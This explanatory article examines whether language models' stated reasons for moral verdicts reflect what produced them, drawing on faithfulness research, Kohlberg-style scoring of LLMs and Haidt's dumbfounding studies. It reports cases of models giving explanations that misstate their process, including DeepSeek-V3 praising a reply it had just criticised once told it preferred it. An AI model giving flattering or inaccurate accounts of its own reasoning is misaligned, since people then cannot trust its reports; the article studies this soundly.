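# Whether verbal explanations elicited from AI systems reflect their moral judgments

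## What it means for an explanation to reflect a moral judgment

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these chatbots moral questions, and researchers also test the models on moral questions, usually by describing a situation and asking whether what someone did was permissible. The verdict is the model's answer, such as "permissible" or "save the five". In many tests, the researchers also ask the model why it gave that answer. An explanation is any text the model offers as the reason for its verdict, whether it comes before or after the verdict.

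A verdict alone reveals little about why a model reached it. Two models may both condemn a lie, one because the lie did harm and the other because the word "lie" nearly always appeared with "wrong" in its training text. Their explanations could reveal this difference if they name what produced each verdict. But an explanation may instead be fluent text that fits the verdict and had no part in producing it, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

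### How a model comes to write a verdict and a reason

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numerical settings, called weights, when the predictions are wrong. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text someone gives it. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers people by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that a checker can confirm.

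No checker exists for moral reasons. A rater can prefer one moral explanation to another but cannot see whether the stated reason influenced the verdict. This is grounds for suspicion about these explanations, but it is not yet evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training and found signs that its explanations became better guides to its behaviour during post-training.

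The finished model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the text so far determines the model's internal state, the state yields a score for each possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the new token joins the text. Whatever the model writes first therefore affects everything that follows. If it has already written "impermissible", it composes its explanation with that word in the text; if it reasons first, the reasoning is in the text when it gives its verdict. The selection rule usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can draw different verdicts on different occasions.

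The same paper gives an example that applies to explanations. Someone tells a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". Asked later which number it chose, the model might answer "seven". But the later question added tokens to the text and so put the model in a new state, and the model may have chosen seven only then. The paper uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or of the reason for a choice, as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier. Readers can easily make this mistake with a post hoc explanation, which the model writes after giving its verdict. Such an explanation is new text rather than a readout of how the model reached its verdict. It could still be right, because the original case is still in the text and the model may process it much as it did the first time.

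Earlier text in a conversation can lead a model to give an explanation that contradicts its judgment, but does not always do so. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an exchange in which DeepSeek-V3 compared two chatbot replies, picked the second and called the first unhelpful and repetitive. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring the first and asked what made that one stronger, and the model praised the reply it had just criticised. This was one case, with a weak initial preference. In a pilot on 100 pairs of replies, the model detected the switch 99 times.

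Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text on the way to an answer. It is tempting to treat this as a transcript of the deciding. The order of writing need not be the order of deciding, however: the experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered models' final answers from their internal states before the reasoning began. (Nor do all language models write from left to right. Diffusion models, as *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) explains, can settle the answer before they fill in the reasoning displayed above it.)

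In one rare case, involving arithmetic, researchers could compare a model's explanation with the process behind it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway computed a rough total while another computed the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance.

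### Three questions about one explanation

Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add, and anyone who believed Claude's account would correctly predict its answers to similar sums, as long as it kept adding correctly. The account is wrong only about how Claude reached its answer. An explanation of a moral verdict can also be right in some ways and wrong in others, so three questions need separate answers: whether it identifies what caused the verdict, whether it lets a reader predict the model's verdicts on new cases, and whether it gives a good reason.

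Philosophers have long distinguished the causes of an action from good reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour whatever the minister's motive. But a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, which explains her action without justifying it. The entry also uses Othello to distinguish the consideration a person acts on from the fact that explains the action. Othello kills Desdemona for her infidelity, which never happened, so the explanation is that he believed she was unfaithful. He could sincerely report his reason and still not give the full explanation.

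For AI systems, causal accuracy is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what caused the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating it from plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation. They worried that a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation, may be worse off than a judge who sees the same forecast with no explanation. They also opposed asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, they wanted faithfulness measured in degrees.

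A hypothetical case shows how the three answers can differ. A nurse tells the mother of a 34-year-old patient, without the patient's permission, that the patient has started treatment for depression. A model answers that the nurse acted wrongly and explains that she broke the patient's confidentiality. A researcher then changes only the patient's age, to 15, so the nurse still lacks permission. The model now answers that the nurse acted permissibly. Suppose both answers stay the same however often the researcher repeats the questions, so the change is not due to chance.

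The two stories are matched cases: they are alike except for one factor, or at most a few known factors. Age is what psychologists call an operative principle, a factor that changes verdicts when it alone varies. Confidentiality is the expressed principle, the factor that the model names as its reason. (The distinction comes from research on people, including the work of Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*.)

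The nurse breaks a confidence in both stories, so the breach cannot account for the difference between the verdicts. Age can, but the explanation never mentions it. This omission does not by itself make the explanation false. To test whether the breach also mattered, the researcher needs another story, in which the 34-year-old has given permission. If the model now finds the nurse's conduct permissible, the breach did matter, and the explanation was true but incomplete. If the model still condemns her, the breach made no difference in that case, and the stated reason may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

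How well an explanation predicts the model's judgments depends on which new cases the tester picks. A reader who knew only the explanation would wrongly expect the model to condemn the nurse of the 15-year-old as well, but might do very well on a thousand stories about adults. A tester who didn't think to vary age would therefore report an excellent score.

Whether the explanation gives a good reason is an ethical question that experiments on the model cannot settle. Breaking a confidence counts against what the nurse did, even if the model reached its verdict by tossing a coin. Age, the factor the model left out, may also be morally relevant, since the parent of a 15-year-old has a claim to know that the parent of a grown woman lacks. If the verdict had changed between ages 34 and 61, the shift would be much harder to defend, but the explanation would be no more or less faithful. A faithful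 and predictive explanation can also give a bad reason, for example if a model wrote that children's secrets do not matter and decided every case accordingly.

Mayne and colleagues found something close to the nurse case in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave the model a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The model answered each version only once, so chance may have contributed to this pair of answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

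Mayne and colleagues base their method on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does with related inputs. This is sensible and gives researchers something to count, but an explanation can predict a model's verdicts without identifying their cause. Suppose the model in the nurse example reacts only to the word "confidential", and that word appears in every story where someone betrays a secret and in no other. The explanation "She broke a confidence" would then predict every verdict but name the wrong cause. Only a story with the word but no betrayal, or a betrayal without the word, would expose the error. Researchers can seldom inspect the cause directly, so they rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their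 conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

### What "the model's moral judgment" can mean

All of this assumes that the model has a moral judgment for its explanation to reflect. It is natural to picture that judgment as a stored belief, something like a sentence in the weights that nurses must keep secrets, which the model looks up in relevant cases. On this picture, an explanation is faithful if it reports that sentence.

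Research on models' internal workings gives this picture limited support, and neither of the two studies described here found a stored verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models with public weights, using pairs of near-identical sentences that end in "is morally" and leave the model to supply the next word. In every model, copying the output of certain components from one sentence of a pair into the other shifted the moral answer. But such components might respond to moral content, to norms of any kind, including etiquette, or only to the word "morally", and telling these apart takes careful controls. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers to detect six kinds of moral concern in models' internal states, and concluded that a model represents "moral tension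 itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

"Reflecting a moral judgment" can also mean something less demanding. Some philosophers hold that believing something means having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances, a view that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to AI agents. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. On either view, a model's moral judgment about nurses and secrets is a stable pattern in its verdicts and need not be stored explicitly in the model. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) similarly measured a model's choice in a scenario by averaging over many wordings of the question.

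Researchers can test whether such patterns exist. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a given patient has kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's apparent degree of belief, from the answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These are questions of fact, though, and moral verdicts may be less consistent. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then stated was associated with which piece of reasoning they had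 written. Part of the pattern therefore depends on the text in front of a model as well as on the model itself.

The evidence about moral judgments is less encouraging. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) looked for what they call a coherent policy, a mapping from situations to verdicts that changes when relevant details change but not when only irrelevant ones do. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each with a moral dilemma. No model met all their conditions in all three, and rewording alone could reverse a verdict. They think the data fit two hypotheses, that there is an underlying policy which the verdicts reflect with errors, or that there is no policy to recover. Three scenarios are too few to decide between these, and results varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.98 out of 1 for coherence when the dilemma concerned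 a chemical spill, but 0.35 when it concerned a financial firm's data policies. A model may well have a moral judgment on one subject and little or none on another.

An explanation can reflect a model's judgment only to the extent that the model's answers follow a pattern. Mayne and colleagues quantified this limit for two open models. Five language models predicted each model's answers without seeing any explanation. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would eliminate 77.8 per cent of their errors about Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent of their errors about Gemma 3 27B. The remaining errors are unavoidable because the two models' own answers vary. The models' actual explanations eliminated about 35 per cent of the errors for each, so inconsistent answers account for some of the shortfall and the explanations account for most of it.

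In the nurse example, a model that condemned her in 55 out of 100 runs would have hardly any judgment for its explanation to reflect, however well it wrote about confidentiality. If it condemned her in 98 runs when the patient was 34 and in 3 when the patient was 15, it would have a definite judgment that depended on the patient's age, and an explanation that mentioned only confidentiality would be incomplete.

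## Interviews that score moral reasons, with people and with models

Psychologists collected moral explanations from people for decades before anyone collected them from language models. The most influential method was the Moral Judgment Interview of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who scored people's reasons and paid little attention to their verdicts. Researchers have since given his dilemmas to language models and scored the answers on his scale. The models score near the top, well above most adults. What these scores show about the models' moral judgments depends on what the scale measured in people and whether it measures the same thing in models.

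### Kohlberg's interview

Kohlberg interviewed 72 Chicago boys, aged 10, 13 and 16, for his 1958 doctorate. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reproduces Kohlberg's most famous dilemma. A woman is close to death from cancer. A druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only $1,000. The druggist will neither lower the price nor let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Should he have stolen it?

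Whatever the answer, the interviewer asks why, and then asks whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Elm and Weber point out in *Measuring Moral Judgment* that all these questions concern what someone should do, and that the interviewer never asks what the person being interviewed would actually do. The interviewer also presents further dilemmas to gather a good sample of the person's moral thinking.

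Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages.

| Stage | What makes an action right | A typical reason in the Heinz case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and escaping punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2 | Serving your own interests, partly through fair deals | His wife might return the favour some day |
| 3 | Having good motives and living up to what family and community expect | He loved his wife, and any husband would do the same |
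| 4 | Keeping the laws that hold society together | If everyone broke the law for a good cause, there would be chaos |
| 5 | Protecting basic rights and changing bad laws democratically | Her right to live outranks his right to property |
| 6 | Following principles that everyone could accept, whatever their position | Even the druggist would put life first if he might turn out to be the wife |

He called Stages 1 and 2 preconventional, Stages 3 and 4 conventional, and Stages 5 and 6 postconventional.

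Kohlberg scored the form of a person's reason because the verdict alone does not determine the stage. Young children at Stage 1 mostly condemn Heinz's theft because it is against the law, and so do many adults at Stage 4. When asked to say more, the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult can explain what laws do for a society. A child can also approve of the theft and still be at Stage 1, reasoning that Heinz asked first and took nothing big, so nobody will punish him.

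He also wanted scorers to look past vocabulary. Crain explains that someone at Stage 4 may talk about the right to life while believing that it comes from the Bible or the authority of some other group. If the group ranked property above life, that person presumably would as well. Someone at Stage 5 uses the same words but has tried to work out what any society ought to value. An interviewer can tell the two apart by asking where the right comes from, but a scorer who has only one short written answer may not be able to.

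The scoring is laborious. Colby and Kohlberg's manual, *The measurement of moral judgment* (1987), fills two volumes, and Elm and Weber count 17 steps in it. The scorer breaks the interview into separate judgments, matches each one to standard examples, and then assigns a stage. By 1987 Kohlberg had stopped scoring Stage 6. He and his colleagues had found nobody who consistently reasoned at that stage, and he had concluded that his dilemmas could not distinguish it from Stage 5.

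### Ranking reasons instead of producing them

In the 1970s James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, devised a quicker instrument, the Defining Issues Test, which doesn't require people to compose their own reasons. They read a dilemma and choose a verdict, or tick "can't decide". They then see 12 statements, each raising a consideration from one of the stages, and rate how important each is to the decision. Finally, they rank the four most important.

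The main result is the P score, which measures how much weight a person gives to postconventional considerations. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, explain how to calculate it for one dilemma. A statement from Stage 5 or 6 earns four points if the person ranks it first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth, and the score is ten times the total. Someone whose first and third choices are postconventional therefore scores 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. Picking at random would give an average of 25 or 33, depending on whether three or four of the 12 statements are postconventional. Typical human scores are about 20 for junior high school students, 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students.

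People might pick statements for how grand they sound, so Rest included some that sound lofty but mean nothing. Researchers discard the results of anyone who ranks too many of these highly.

Rest and his colleagues thought that ranking gave a fairer picture than interviewing. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) argued that people can recognise a moral consideration as important without being able to build an argument from it. Similarly, most people cannot recall their telephone number of ten years ago, but many could pick it out of a list of five. Postconventional thinking is rare in Kohlberg's interviews and much more common in Rest's test. Elm and Weber warn against comparing the two sets of results directly, since someone who scores at Stage 4 in the interview might well look like a Stage 5 reasoner on the test.

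### What the evidence supported

Kohlberg's method assumes that people know why they judge as they do and can explain it. Rest and colleagues rejected this assumption. They argued that people can report the products of their thinking but are much worse at reporting the operations that led there. In one experiment they cite, people saw irregular polygons too briefly to recognise them afterwards, yet liked them better than new ones and could not say why. Rest and colleagues also found it odd that, in published interviews, Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like John Rawls, the philosopher whose theory of justice he had used to define Stage 6, while Carol Gilligan's sounded like feminists. Gilligan had criticised Kohlberg's theory as sexist.

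Rest's test removes the need for people to put their reasons into words, but it keeps the rest of the assumption. He and his colleagues presumed that a statement earns a high rank when it activates a way of thinking the person already has, and that these ways of thinking guide the person's moral judgments. Both methods therefore treat the reasons that people give or choose as a sign of what produced their verdicts. (Jonathan Haidt later argued that the verdict usually comes first, by intuition, and the reasons afterwards.)

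Supporters of the two instruments had a good deal of evidence. Independent scorers of Kohlberg's interviews agreed closely. In two early studies that followed the same teenagers over time, some seemed to skip a stage or slip back, so Kohlberg rewrote the scoring system. *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), which followed 58 boys for 20 years, reported better results with the new version. Kohlberg and his colleagues built the system on interviews with seven of the boys and tested it on the other 51. Nobody skipped a stage, and only about 6 per cent showed signs of slipping back. Testing on fresh cases was right, but a theory that fits only after its inventor has changed the scoring deserves some suspicion, and all 58 participants were male.

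Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) assessed the Defining Issues Test in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, drawing on more than 400 published articles. Level of education accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores in large mixed samples. Across a dozen studies with 755 students, scores rose by a large 0.8 standard deviations during college. Higher scores were associated with better behaviour or professional decisions on 32 of 47 measures, and people who took the test twice got similar results. However, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated an earlier analysis with 234 people, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear evidence that the stages of moral judgment formed an order.

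If all the favourable findings are right, they establish that the scores are fairly stable, rise with age and schooling, and are related to other things people do, but not that a person's reasons produced that person's verdicts. A boy could move from Stage 3 to Stage 4 over ten years, with every scorer in agreement, simply by learning better ways to defend verdicts that he reached by other means.

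The evidence on prediction is stronger. Combined with measures of cultural ideology, Defining Issues Test scores accounted for up to two-thirds of the variation in people's opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech. But this result holds across a population, and upbringing could shape both the reasons people rank highly and their opinions. It doesn't show that one person's explanation of one verdict can predict what they would say if the case changed.

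The stages most directly measure how good a reason is by Kohlberg's standards. He held that each stage is more adequate than the one below it, and Rest and colleagues agreed that higher stages are ethically better. Many philosophers thought this view too partial to Rawls. Whoever is right, a high score means that a reason resembles the kind Kohlberg admired, but it doesn't show how, if at all, the reason is connected to the verdict.

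### Kohlberg's scale applied to language models

The first researchers to try this with chatbots used Rest's test. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reported that ChatGPT scored about as well as undergraduates on a short version of the test. Tanmay and colleagues gave seven models five of Rest's dilemmas and four of their own. GPT-4 averaged 55.68, in the range of graduate students. The older GPT-3 averaged 29.84, slightly below the score expected from random picking, and often just chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.

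These models are long out of date, but the studies already showed mismatches between their verdicts and their reasons. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, posed the same nine dilemmas to three models in six languages. Reasoning scores were high in both English and Russian, yet the verdicts in the two languages differed considerably. In one dilemma, an employer in a prejudiced community must decide whether to hire a member of a minority. All three models favoured hiring, but the considerations they ranked highest came mostly from the self-interested and personal stages.

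Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, went back to free answers, which are closer to what Kohlberg collected. They tested 13 models, from the small Ministral 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The six dilemmas were the Heinz case, a trolley problem, a lifeboat, a doctor's duty to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered every dilemma under three kinds of prompt: a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. This produced more than 600 answers. Another language model then assigned each answer a stage.

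The judge placed 55 per cent of the answers at Stage 5 and 31 per cent at Stage 6, which together make up the postconventional level. Kasat and colleagues assumed that about 20 per cent of human adults are at that level and about half are at Stage 4. Model size made only a modest difference, and even the lowest-scoring model averaged 5.00. The prompt also made little difference. The average rose from 5.20 for the plain question to 5.61 for the moral philosopher, a difference small enough to be chance. Averages for the six dilemmas lay between 5.28 and 5.61. The researchers reported a consistency coefficient above 0.90 for every model, where 1 is perfect consistency, and put the human figure below 0.60.

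Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each reason with the action the model recommended. Overall, the two were fairly strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling".

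They call the whole pattern "moral ventriloquism". On this reading, post-training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without giving them the reasoning that such talk normally expresses. They regard the high-stage language as demonstrated and the missing reasoning as a hypothesis that only evidence from inside the models could settle.

### Is it ventriloquism?

The finding looks solid in outline, but some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives Stage 4 as 10 per cent of all answers in one place. Elsewhere, only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o give Stage 4 answers, at about 11 per cent of each model's answers, which would be less than 2 per cent of the total. The paper also measures how far each model's distribution of stages is from the human one, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. One caption gives a range of 0.20 to 0.76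 across the models, while another puts every model above 0.60.

The human side of the comparison is rougher still. Its percentages are round numbers, and Kasat and colleagues attribute them partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded whom people would spare in driverless-car accidents but did not score their reasons by stage. Kasat and colleagues also assume that 5 per cent of adults are at Stage 6, which Kohlberg had stopped scoring. The gap remains despite these problems. Crain reports that Stage 5 never became common even among the men Kohlberg followed into their thirties, so the true human figure on the interview may be below 20 per cent. On Rest's test, however, ordinary adults give 40 per cent or more of their ranking points to postconventional statements. The models therefore look much more unusual when people must produce such reasons than when they only have to recognise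 them.

A bigger difficulty is the inference that models aren't reasoning because their answers differ from people's. Kasat and colleagues say that if models really developed moral reasoning, their answers would follow the human path, improving with size and settling around Stage 4. It is hard to see why they would, since Kohlberg's sequence describes how moral reasoning develops as children grow up, while a language model learns from text written by adults, some of them moral philosophers. Students in a graduate ethics seminar would also give far more Stage 5 answers than the general population, and nobody would take this as a sign that they were faking.

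#### Consistency across dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues also find the models' consistency suspicious. They argue that a system that gives identical outputs to different problems is not reasoning about those problems. Kohlberg would have concluded nearly the opposite, because he believed that a stage was a general pattern of thought that should show up across many kinds of issue. People scored at their main stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas, and he counted this in favour of his theory. If moderate consistency is evidence of a real way of thinking in people, it is odd to treat the models' greater consistency as evidence against one.

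The high coefficient may not mean much, because when nearly every answer scores 5 or 6, the scores can't differ much between dilemmas, however differently a model treats them. The calculation is also puzzling. According to the paper's appendix, it treats the models as the things being measured and the dilemmas as the raters. This would give one value for the whole group, not one for each model, and a high value would mean that the same models tend to score higher on all six dilemmas. The paper is also inconsistent about the results, since the text reports a value above 0.90 for every model but a caption describes the consistency of DeepSeek V3.1 as notably low.

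Across all the models, nearly every answer favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise cases, and nearly every answer favoured following it in the doctor's case. Verdicts on the Heinz and lifeboat cases fell in between. So the models did respond to differences between the problems, but the stage labels did not show this, because an answer about a patient's right to the truth and one about a hungry family's right to eat can both score 5.

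#### Reasons that do not match actions

The decoupling finding bears most directly on whether a stated reason produced the verdict, but it rests on a doubtful way of classifying actions. Kasat and colleagues treat breaking a rule as the principled choice, the one that postconventional reasoning should lead to. Suppose a model's answer is that a doctor must tell a patient the truth because the patient has a right to know. This answer coherently supports keeping a rule with a Stage 5 reason, yet it would count as a mismatch under this classification. Crain notes that people at Stage 5 do not generally favour breaking laws, and Kohlberg scored reasons because either verdict can come with reasons from different stages.

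The overall association of 0.61 is no easier to interpret. Models may act on their stated reasons, or the dilemma may equally well influence both the reasons and the choices. A trolley problem, for example, may tend to draw both loftier language and more willingness to break a rule, without either causing the other.

#### Where the high-stage language comes from

Kasat and colleagues suspect that models' Stage 5 and 6 language comes from post-training, which is plausible. In a study by Rest in the 1970s, adolescents heard arguments from different stages and preferred the highest, whether or not they fully understood it. If the people who rate chatbot answers share this preference, training on their ratings would reward Stage 5 and 6 language. That would explain why this language is so widespread, but a model could learn it this way and still act on the reasons it gives.

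The study cannot confirm the suspicion, because it included no base models. As a partial substitute, Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they say had less moral training and scored lower. It did use a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than GPT-4o's 5.22. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size from the same family, averaged 5.00.

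The scoring could also be circular, as the researchers concede, because the highest stages resemble what developers train models to say and the judging models have had the same kind of training. They tried three different judges, whose average scores were close (5.35, 5.42 and 5.47). But close averages don't show that the judges agreed on individual answers, and no human scorer checked any of them. The judges also saw only the finished answers. If a model wrote that the right to life outweighs property, nobody asked it where that right comes from, so the judges had little protection against the mistake Kohlberg warned about, scoring the label instead of the thinking behind it.

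Ventriloquism therefore remains possible, but most of the evidence for it concerns how advanced the models' reasons are, which doesn't show whether those reasons produced the verdicts. Kasat and colleagues suggest a better test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer differs from the correct action.

One of Kohlberg's own interviews points to a simpler version. A young man defended Heinz by saying that life matters more than property, then said Heinz should save even a stranger, since the value of life means any life. A researcher could test a model on this by making the dying woman a stranger and changing nothing else. If the model approves of stealing for a wife but not for a stranger, the marriage affected its verdict, and an explanation based only on the value of life was incomplete.

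## Interviews in which people cannot defend their verdicts

Kohlberg's interviewers asked people for their reasons and scored the answers. Around 2000, the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues also asked people for reasons, but their interviewer then argued against whatever people said. Many participants ran out of reasons and kept their verdict anyway. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when someone holds to a moral verdict while admitting they can give no reason for it. If someone keeps a verdict after losing every reason they offered for it, the verdict probably did not depend on those reasons. Psychologists still disagree about whether the participants had really lost all their reasons.

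### Haidt's model of moral judgment

Haidt (2001) opened *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college. They are staying alone in a cabin in France and decide to have sex. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide never to do it again, and they keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt then asks whether it was OK for them to have sex.

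Most people immediately answer that it was wrong and then look for reasons. Some mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They also predict emotional damage, although nobody in the story suffers any. Eventually, many admit that they can't explain why it is wrong but say they just know it is.

In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a moral verdict usually comes from an intuition, a sudden sense that something is good or bad, and the person is not aware of having weighed evidence. Conscious reasoning mostly starts later, when somebody asks for a justification, and the person then behaves like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Haidt proposed this model as an alternative to what he called the rationalist view, in which people reach verdicts by thinking about harm, rights and fairness. He attributed that view to Kohlberg, among others.

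Haidt's model has six processes. For example, Ann hears that her manager took credit for a trainee's work, and she immediately disapproves. She then looks for arguments to support this judgment. When she shares them with her friend Ben, they may give him an intuition too. Ben may also come to disapprove simply because Ann does. Haidt thought that these four processes account for most moral judgment and that the other two are rarer. Ann might reason her way to a verdict that overrides a weak intuition, or she might imagine the manager's side and so feel a competing intuition.

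In this model, a person's reasoning therefore mainly influences other people's moral judgments. Haidt was describing how people judge rather than how they should, and he accepted that following intuition can lead to disastrous public policy. He presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on subjects other than morality.

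Some of his evidence did concern morality. Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found that people who condemned acts such as abortion also tended to believe that they were harmful, and concluded that the belief led to the verdict. Haidt pointed out that the verdict could equally have led to the belief. In a 1993 study, he and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning the toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, but they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the acts would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. This is suggestive, but the answers about harm were nearly all the same, so they couldn't have predicted much.

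Haidt also argued that moral interviews like Kohlberg's may create the reasoning they are meant to reveal. The interviewer is a stranger who challenges every answer, which forces people to think in a laboured way that they may seldom use otherwise.

### The dumbfounding interviews

The Julie and Mark story comes from *Moral dumbfounding*, a Lund University report by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000). The researchers used five tasks. One was Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, which they expected to make people reason. Two were taboo stories, one about Julie and Mark and one about a woman at a medical school who cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated for research. In the other two, the researchers asked participants to drink juice before and after someone dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and offered them two dollars to sign a paper selling their soul to the experimenter and then rip it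 up. A note at the bottom of the paper stated that it was not legally binding.

The researchers designed the taboo stories so that the acts would immediately seem wrong but harm no one. Harm is the reason people in Western cultures most often give for condemning something. If people condemn acts because of the harm involved, they should have little to say against a harmless act, and perhaps should stop condemning it.

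The interviewer asked whether the act was wrong, or whether the participant would do it, noted the answer and any argument, and then played devil's advocate. If a participant condemned the act, the interviewer mainly replied that it had done no harm and that being disgusting does not make something wrong. After each task, participants rated how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how much they had relied on reasoning or on gut feeling.

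The researchers counted what they called unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!" They also counted statements in which participants admitted they could not explain why they thought something was wrong. *What is moral dumbfounding?*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the number of these admissions for four of the tasks.

| Task | Admissions of being unable to explain | People who made them |
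|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 2 | 2 |
| Julie and Mark | 38 | 23 |
| Eating human flesh | 24 | 11 |
| Selling one's soul | 22 | 13 |

The comparison with Heinz is the most valuable part of the study, because people who were merely inarticulate, or intimidated by the interviewer, should have struggled with Heinz too. Few participants gave up their verdicts on Julie and Mark. Approval of what the siblings did rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent at the end.

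The original dumbfounding study is still thin evidence for such an influential idea. McHugh (2018), in the doctoral thesis *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"*, notes that the final sample was 30 people, that no peer-reviewed journal published the study, and that the number of participants counted as dumbfounded was never reported. Haidt and Björklund later mentioned a second experiment, in which a distracting task made people more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. This would be striking if it held up, since interfering with the reasoning behind a verdict should affect the verdict too. But they did not report that experiment in the original manuscript. McHugh ran four studies with distracting tasks and three that tried to make reasons easier to find, and he found only weak support for the explanations he was testing.

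### Whether people really had no reasons

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) made the most detailed criticism of the interviews. They argued that participants had good reasons for their verdicts but that the interviewer had ruled these out.

One such reason was that the participants didn't believe the story. It stated that the siblings' relationship did not suffer, but people judge such claims by what they already know about families. Royzman and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people read invented cases suggesting that risk-takers make better, or worse, firefighters. Most still believed in the link after the experimenters told them that the evidence was worthless. Royzman and colleagues gave the Julie and Mark story to 24 students and asked how believable it was that the siblings would keep their secret and that their relationship would not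 suffer. The students largely accepted the secrecy. Across their studies, though, Royzman and colleagues found that people tended not to believe that the act was harmless.

The devil's advocate can also lead participants to drop reasons they still believe. When an interviewer answers a worry about the siblings' relationship by insisting that no harm was done, a polite participant may take this as an instruction to stop talking about harm. In their second study, Royzman and colleagues got participants to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding even though they had reasons that the counter-arguments did not address. The participants later took back their admissions that they had no reasons.

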